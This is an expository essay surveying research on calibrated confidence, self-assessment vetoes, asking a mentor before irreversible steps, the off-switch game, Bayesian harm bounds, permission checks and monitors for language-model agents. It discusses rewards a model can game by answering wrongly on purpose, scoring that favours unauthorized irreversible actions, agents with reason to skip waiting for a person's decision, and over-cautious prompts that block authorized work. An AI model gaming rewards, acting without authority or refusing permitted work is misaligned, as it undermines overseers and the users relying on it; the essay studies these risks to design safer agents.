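Stating the target matters because a hidden penalty favors whichever model happens to be cautious to the right degree. With a stated target, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call *behavioral calibration*. An examiner can check this by running the same questions with several targets and comparing the error rates, without asking the model for probabilities. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add stated targets to the main benchmarks, because a separate test for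 false answers would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing.

The proposal removes a reason to guess, but it doesn't give a model new information about when it is right. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to answers that are right 80% of the time will still answer when the target is 0.95, and will lose 3 points per question on average. The scheme also penalizes every wrong answer equally, although deleting the wrong directory could destroy either an old log or somebody's only copy of a manuscript.

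### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also have the model state a confidence q, and use the reward

$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

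If the reward were only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Combining the two terms prevents this. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the combination can still favor a deliberately wrong answer, which has an expected reward of 0, over an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right, which has an expected reward of about −0.07.

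Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs to vary the uncertainty.

| Training and prompt | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
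| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, prompted to discuss its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, no discussion of uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, with discussion | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration on unfamiliar datasets worse than in the original model. The new reward greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, and helped far more than a prompt did. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is about ten times the gap between 0.97 and the 0.95 threshold. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to such questions that couldn't all be right.

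Results for other rewards suggest that the choice of target matters. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model to match uncertainty targets based on entropy, and its calibration error on trivia and search questions fell from 42% to 7.2%. A version trained with the Brier score reached 15.7%. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the error was 3.2% for the entropy version, 33.3% for the Brier version and 32.2% for the original model. Damani and colleagues' Brier-based reward did improve calibration on unfamiliar datasets, so whether such a reward helps there seems to depend on details that differ between the two experiments.

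All of these rewards depend on whether an answer is right, and an answer can be right by luck. *RL-ARC* (2026) comes closer to assessing justification by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. A model could then report that its answer is probably correct but its reasoning is weak, though developers would still have to decide how the agent should act on that report.

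### When a self-assessment rejects a conclusion

The simplest policy is to withdraw any conclusion that the agent's self-assessment rejects. Agolli calls this the *veto* and argues that it can make an agent worse at keeping sound conclusions and discarding unsound ones.

In his example, an agent examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually contain mistakes, but doesn't identify any in this case. The agent accepts the warning when assessing its own reasoning, but still believes its conclusion. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

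The source code is first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether the function is safe. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether the agent reasoned well. Philosophers disagree about what should happen when higher-order evidence is misleading, as it is here:

- On *defeat views*, the warning removes the justification that the code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion.
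- On the *right-reason view*, defended by Michael Titelbaum, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. The agent should keep its conclusion and give up the judgment that it is unjustified.
- On *level-splitting views*, the code can still justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the negative judgment, so the agent may rationally keep both.

Only the first of these supports the veto, but the veto has a practical defense that doesn't depend on which view is right. Agolli takes it from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who is a level-splitter. An agent that can't tell misleading warnings from accurate ones can either ignore them all or obey them all, and if most warnings are accurate, it does better to obey. Resisting only the misleading warnings would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people normally can't do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors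 they had failed to notice.

Agolli replies that an artificial agent might be able to, because part of the agent could respond to an internal signal of sound reasoning that its self-assessment can't access. The gap between what classifiers find in a model's activations and what the model reports makes this plausible. But the studies that found this gap measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a current system has such a signal.

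### A thousand warnings

Agolli's worked example shows what such a signal could do. An agent receives 1,000 warnings, and 900 are accurate. The internal signal is present in 95 of the 100 cases where the agent's reasoning was sound and in 45 of the 900 where it wasn't. The self-assessment can't use this signal, but it has its own check, which the process that keeps conclusions doesn't use.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
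|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 | 97% |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 | 56% |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 | 0.4% |

Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and giving up a conclusion scores 0. Obeying every warning scores 0, and ignoring every warning scores −800. Keeping only the 140 conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45, or 50. If the agent then adds the veto, it also gives up the conclusions in the second row, and its score falls to 37.

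The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, yet the veto does harm. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would have kept a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a self-assessment should overrule the agent when they disagree.

The result depends heavily on the scoring. If keeping an unsound conclusion loses 1.3 instead of 1, keeping the 101 disputed conclusions loses slightly more than it gains, and the veto helps. Agolli also concedes that a 56% chance of being sound may not be enough for outright belief. The agent would then be keeping a hypothesis worth investigating, and most supporters of the veto would have no reason to forbid that.

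The opposite policy, making the self-assessment approve whatever conclusions the agent keeps, is no safer. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, so the agent should drop it. But nobody could distinguish this agent from the one that found the vulnerability by looking only at the conflict between conclusion and self-assessment. Rewarding an agent for agreement between its conclusions and self-assessments has the same weakness, because the agent can get the reward by making either worse.

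Agolli would let a negative self-assessment trigger further scrutiny, but would let it cancel conclusions only if evidence shows that doing so improves the conclusions the agent keeps. He would also include the internal signal as one input to the self-assessment, alongside its own checks.

### The worry about bootstrapping

The strongest objection to letting an agent keep conclusions it judges unjustified is that it could then explain away any criticism and so never learn from a warning. It could reason that the function is vulnerable, that its evidence doesn't support this, and that the evidence must therefore be misleading. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, because the agent uses the disputed conclusion to dismiss the doubt about it.

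Agolli answers that the agent's reliability in resisting warnings has to be established by comparing its past decisions with the facts. This record doesn't depend on the present conclusion being true. The agent can cite it as a doctor can cite her past success with difficult diagnoses, as long as someone else confirmed those diagnoses.

This answers the objection in principle but requires a lot of data. In the example, 1,000 warnings produce only 101 disagreements. If the self-assessment were right in half of such cases, a sample of 101 would still contain 57 or more sound conclusions about 12% of the time, so even the numbers in Agolli's example would be weak evidence against the veto. The record must also come from similar cases, and a warning may be correct because the present case is unlike the earlier ones. A record of correctly resisting warnings about log folders would do little to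 support a conclusion about directory D.

Agolli proposes four experiments that could show whether real systems resemble his example:

1. Collect investigations whose soundness is known, including true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning. Issue warnings, and measure whether an internal signal separates sound from unsound reasoning in the cases the self-assessment rejects.
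2. Change the signal and see whether the agent keeps different conclusions while its self-assessment stays the same. Then change the evaluator's record and see whether the reverse happens.
3. Compare the veto, training for agreement, and giving the self-assessment access to the signal, using the same investigations for each.
4. Check whether training has changed the self-assessment or only what the agent reports, for example by asking it in a different way to locate the error.

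The first experiment matters most for a rule about when to act. If no signal distinguishes sound from unsound reasoning in the rejected cases, the practical argument for the veto holds.

### Keeping a belief but delaying the action

Agolli lets a negative self-assessment influence actions more than beliefs. An agent may keep a conclusion and still have decisive reason to qualify what it reports, seek independent confirmation, or postpone an irreversible step.

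The directory payoffs show that a self-assessment veto that does harm when applied to beliefs can prevent a large loss when applied to deletions. Suppose the 1,000 conclusions each say that some directory is unused, and that the sound ones are true and the unsound ones false. Under Agolli's scoring, the agent should keep all 140 conclusions that have the signal. But if it deleted all 140 directories, it would gain 1 for each of the 95 that are unused and lose 19 for each of the 45 that are in use, for a total of −760. If it deleted only the 39 that the self-assessment also approves, 38 would be unused and one would be in use, for a total of 19.

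The agent needs both the signal and the self-assessment before it deletes anything. If it relied on the self-assessment alone, it would delete 60 directories, 20 of them because of false conclusions, for a total of −340.

For the 101 disputed directories, the agent can still act on its conclusion in reversible ways, such as compressing the files, and ask the owner before deleting anything. If she always answers correctly and each question reduces the payoff by 0.2, asking about these 101 adds 36.8 to the total. Under the same assumptions, the agent should also ask about the other 39, since their 97% chance of being unused is below the 98.9% needed to justify deleting without asking. Asking about all 140 brings the total to 67.

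## Agents that take many steps, some of them irreversible

The steps in most tasks depend on each other, unlike the 140 deletions in the last example, where each gain or loss was independent. An agent that moves a database to a new server has to copy the files, check the copy, redirect the users and delete the original, and a mistake in any step can ruin the whole job.

### Errors that build up over a task

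As with Rivest and Sloan's subconcepts, small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 succeed only about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance that all 50 succeed, each step needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9%.

A threshold that suits a single decision can therefore be far too low for one step of a longer task. Suppose the usual payoffs apply to the whole task, with +1 if every step succeeds and −19 if any step fails. An agent that goes ahead whenever a step has a 95% chance of success may have only a 7.7% chance of completing the task, which gives an expected payoff of about −17.5.

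Real steps are rarely independent. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance that all of them succeed can range from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 99%, if a single misunderstanding would ruin every step. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% per step keeps the chance of any error to at most 5% in either case, because that chance is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But it takes 2,995 error-free cases to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%.

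If the agent can notice and repair any error in 45 of the 50 steps, only the other five have to succeed the first time, and a 99% chance of success is enough for each. So it makes sense to save most questions for the irreversible steps. However, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an unverified assumption at step two becomes the basis for the steps that follow. An agent that mistakes the live server for the test server may carry out every later step correctly on the wrong machine.

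### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and then it can't go back.

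Plaut and colleagues also criticize a common way of scoring such agents, which compares an agent with a better policy only from the states the agent has already reached. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what a *mentor*, a supervisor whom the agent can ask for help, would have earned from the same starting point.

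### Pessimism about unfamiliar events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent with a mentor. The agent has a list of *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 0.95.
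2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. This reward is the plan's *pessimistic value*.
3. It picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward it would expect if the mentor took over.
4. If that reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

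Step 2 is maximin with a set of models taken from a Bayesian posterior. Cohen and Hutter prove that it makes the agent respect precedent. For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model, and $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of a rival model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough, the rival stays among the models the agent considers, so any plan that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

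Designers don't have to describe E in advance, which is the main attraction of the result. But they can't easily tell whether β is high enough, because that depends on $c_E$, which nobody can calculate for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $c_E$ is 0.01, limiting the probability to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. If the mentor first acts alone until the true model has a probability of 0.5, a β of 0.99995 is enough.

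The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened. If the mentor has ever deleted a directory that was in use, the theorem no longer covers the agent doing the same, but it still covers narrower unprecedented events, such as deleting a payroll database.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no limit on the number of questions it asks. They assume that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount. The calculations are feasible only for very simple classes of models.

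### How often the agent must ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the Bayesian calculation with a measure of similarity. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the overall chance is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's:

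$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input x. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the regret and the share of steps with questions to approach zero as T grows. Most work on learning requires only the average error to approach zero. By that standard, an agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is doing well, even if any one of them could be fatal.

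Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume *local generalization*, which means that if an agent copies the mentor's action from a similar input, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. This assumption alone does not ensure that an agent can avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Suppose L is 1, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct action out of two. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess there, so it chooses the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding one altogether is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would always avoid it. They prove that any agent can face a problem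 like this, with regret approaching 1, if the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

The agent can succeed if it knows a simple enough class of policies that includes the mentor's. It is enough for the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. It is also enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. The cutoffs for directory ages meet only the second condition.

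The algorithm gives each policy a weight, queries the mentor at random steps, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It also queries the mentor when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen for any sufficiently close earlier input. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. With n features and T steps, regret is at most on the order of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries is at most on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table gives the values of these expressions for a million steps, without constant and logarithmic factors.

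| Number of features | Regret | Share of steps with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The omitted factors could be large, so the table shows only how quickly the guarantee weakens as features are added. With ten features, the last column would not fall to 10% until T reached 10⁴².

The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Earlier results of this kind assumed finitely many states, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them.

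Like KnowNo's guarantee, these results depend on the person giving good answers, because an agent that matches a careless mentor will also be careless. They also assume that similar inputs carry similar risks. The tax archive that nobody has opened for three years looks like many directories that the owner was happy to delete, so an agent that compares only age and size would not ask before deleting it.

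### The off-switch game

An agent can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action with value u to a person. It can take the action, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. If she knows u and allows the action only when u is positive, the robot's gain from waiting is

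$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\max(u,0)]-\max(\mathbb E[u],0),$$

which is never negative.

Suppose an agent knows that a directory is unused but not whether the owner wants to keep it as a record. There is an 80% chance that she wants it deleted, which makes deletion worth +1, and a 20% chance that she wants to keep it, which makes deletion worth −2. Deleting it now has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the agent waits for her decision, the expected value is 0.8. The gain of 0.4 is the value of the information in her answer.

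The incentive to wait weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2e. When e is above one third, this is less than the value of deleting immediately. If e is 10%, an agent that is more than about 95% sure she wants the directory gone expects to do better by deleting it immediately. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A robot that is certain of the action's value has a reason to wait only if the person is rational, while one that is too uncertain waits so often that it is not much use.

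The simple game also assumes that waiting has no downside. A more serious problem is that the agent's incentive to wait depends on its beliefs. An agent that is confident but wrong about what the owner wants has little reason to wait, even though this is when the owner has the most reason to stop it.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes checking an agent's actions with a separate Bayesian system. The system considers a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the system needs an upper limit on the probability of harm that is likely to hold whichever one is.

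The argument relies on a fact that Cohen and Hutter also use. If the true theory $i^*$ has prior probability $P(i^*)$, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is at most δ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm at every step is at most

$$\sup_i \frac{P(i\mid Z)\,h_i}{\delta P(i^*)},$$

where Z is the data so far and $h_i$ is the probability of harm according to theory i. A tighter limit is the highest $h_i$ among theories whose posterior probability is at least $\delta P(i^*)$.

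Suppose there are three theories about deleting a directory, each with a prior probability of at least 0.1, and δ is 0.05. The cutoff is then 0.005.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 100% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.5%, which is low enough to justify the deletion at the usual payoffs. The first formula gives an upper limit of 1.96, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The tighter limit is 20%, because theory 2 is still above the cutoff. A system that requires a limit below 5% would therefore block the deletion until further evidence counted against theory 2.

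The 5% risk of having excluded the true theory covers all steps together, but the risk of harm can still add up across steps. If the system allows a 5% chance of harm at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful step can reach 92%. To keep that chance to 5% for the whole task, the limit on each step would have to be about 0.1%.

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is in the set, that the designers can put a lower limit on its prior, and that every theory defines harm correctly. Large sets of theories make the system extremely cautious. With a million theories with equal priors, the cutoff is 1 in 20 million, so even a theory with almost no support can block an action.

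For language-model agents, the proposal is still mostly theoretical. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several unsolved parts of the wider project. Researchers still have to decide how to express the theories and their priors, check whether neural networks sample theories with the right probabilities, and test whether the resulting answers are honest.

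### Permission as a separate condition

None of these calculations gives an agent the authority to act. In a test scenario from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a user tells an agent to pay Sarah Smith a $5,000 bonus for her fourth-quarter performance. The agent knows who should get the money, how much and why, but nobody has given the explicit approval that such a payment requires, and more evidence about Sarah's performance would not supply it.

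The agent may be uncertain whether it has approval. For example, "Go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed" refers to an earlier conversation that may have been about another database. This is a question of fact, but the agent should settle it by asking someone who can approve the deletion, not by studying the database. Approval doesn't settle other facts. If an owner approves the deletion of unused folders, the agent still needs to know which folders are unused.

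A rule that only penalizes lack of authority can still favor an unauthorized action. Liu, Jiao and colleagues choose between options using a score that subtracts η times the probability of an unauthorized irreversible change. If η is 0.5, an action that is certain to succeed and certain to make such a change scores 0.5. Asking for approval scores only 0.4 if it leads to success 40% of the time, so the unauthorized action wins. Making authority a condition for acting prevents this.

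Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give each of their three triggers for pausing its own response:

- **Missing specification.** Asked to give "Sarah" a bonus when the company employs two people of that name, the agent asks which one.
- **Unverified state.** After restarting a server, the agent checks that it is running before reporting success. If a limited check doesn't settle the matter, it hands the task to a person.
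- **Missing authority.** The agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval. The operator's policy, not the model's judgment, determines which actions need it.

### Experiments on agents that pause or quit

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested these triggers on seven models in 144 simulated tasks in human resources and server management. In 120 tasks the agent should have paused, and in 24 it already had everything it needed. They compared a basic prompt, a prompt with instructions to be cautious, and checks that run outside the model before each tool call. For approvals, a separate GPT-4o model classified whether the user had authorized the action, based on the conversation. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of authorized actions completed without unnecessary friction.

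| Model | Basic prompt | Cautious prompt | Runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

The cautious prompt made GPT-4o almost useless for authorized tasks, while the runtime checks did well on both measures. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the prompt, because the agent with runtime checks was also told not to ask again once the user had confirmed, which may explain part of the improvement in completed tasks. The sample is also small. Completing 22 of 24 authorized tasks is consistent with a failure rate as high as 24%, and the tasks are paraphrases of only 24 originals, so they aren't independent.

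In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler measure of letting the agent quit. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. The instructions in these tasks are harmless but leave out important details. One prompt merely told the agent that it could quit. A stricter one required it to quit if it needed more information or could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

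The table compares the stricter prompt with a prompt that gives no option to quit. The stricter prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
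| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, partly because the average includes models that rarely quit. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because Bonagiri and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to go wrong, and helpfulness was low even before the agents could quit.

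The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent quit ordinary work. An agent that literally followed an instruction to quit unless it can rule out harm would need the kind of certainty a KWIK learner needs before it could continue, and agents seldom have that. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's authorized tasks show how serious the downside of caution can be when the agent should go ahead.

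### What supports a claim, and whether it still does

Over a long task, an agent often relies on notes it made many steps earlier. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent helping a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that the draft is ready. She then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the application.

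Alglave and Cousot define formal rules that let an agent rely on a message only if the message asserts a supported claim, the evidence is current, and the agent has authority for the change it is about to make. They also describe a guard that approves an action only if it would be acceptable in every possible world that matches the observations. If a file server's logs look the same whether a person or the nightly backup opened a file, the guard has to treat both cases alike.

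They proved theorems about these rules and worked through the passport example with software, but they did not measure how language-model agents perform under the rules. Application developers still have to supply the domain knowledge, the meaning of each message, and the policy on authority.

An agent can also lose track of where a claim came from. Suppose it asks a second language model whether a directory is safe to delete, and the tool result is "low risk". Many agent programs store that answer the same way as a reading from the access logs. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls this *semantic laundering*, because a guess gains the status of an observation just by passing through a tool. The paper proposes labeling each tool as an *observer*, which reads the state of the world, a *computation*, which transforms observations by fixed rules,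 or a *generator*, such as a language model, and never counting a generator's output as an observation.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments. The labels would stop an agent from treating a model's opinion about directory D as if somebody had looked inside. But they would also treat every generator's output as weak support, which seems too strict. A model that has been right about 970 of 1,000 comparable directories provides good evidence about the next one, while an observer can return stale or altered data. Their rule would treat GPT-4o's judgments of approvals in the runtime checks as weak support, however accurate they turned out to be.

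Sometimes an agent's stored facts are all correct, but it interprets them by rules that no longer apply. For example, it may correctly record that nobody has opened a project folder for two years, but apply a rule that predates the company's decision to keep all project files for ten. Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, proposes a monitor that checks whether the agent's *schema*, the explicit frame it uses to interpret information, still fits the situation. Each schema would have validity conditions that a program can check. As signs of a mismatch accumulated, the monitor would restrict the agent's freedom to act, pass the decision to a person, or switch to another schema that had already been validated.

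The monitor needs at least one source of information that the agent neither produces nor passes on, since otherwise the two could share a mistake. Wetzk presents the framework as conceptual, with eight predictions that nobody has yet tested. In the project-folder example, the framework would work only if somebody had listed the company's retention policy among the conditions and given the monitor direct access to the current version.
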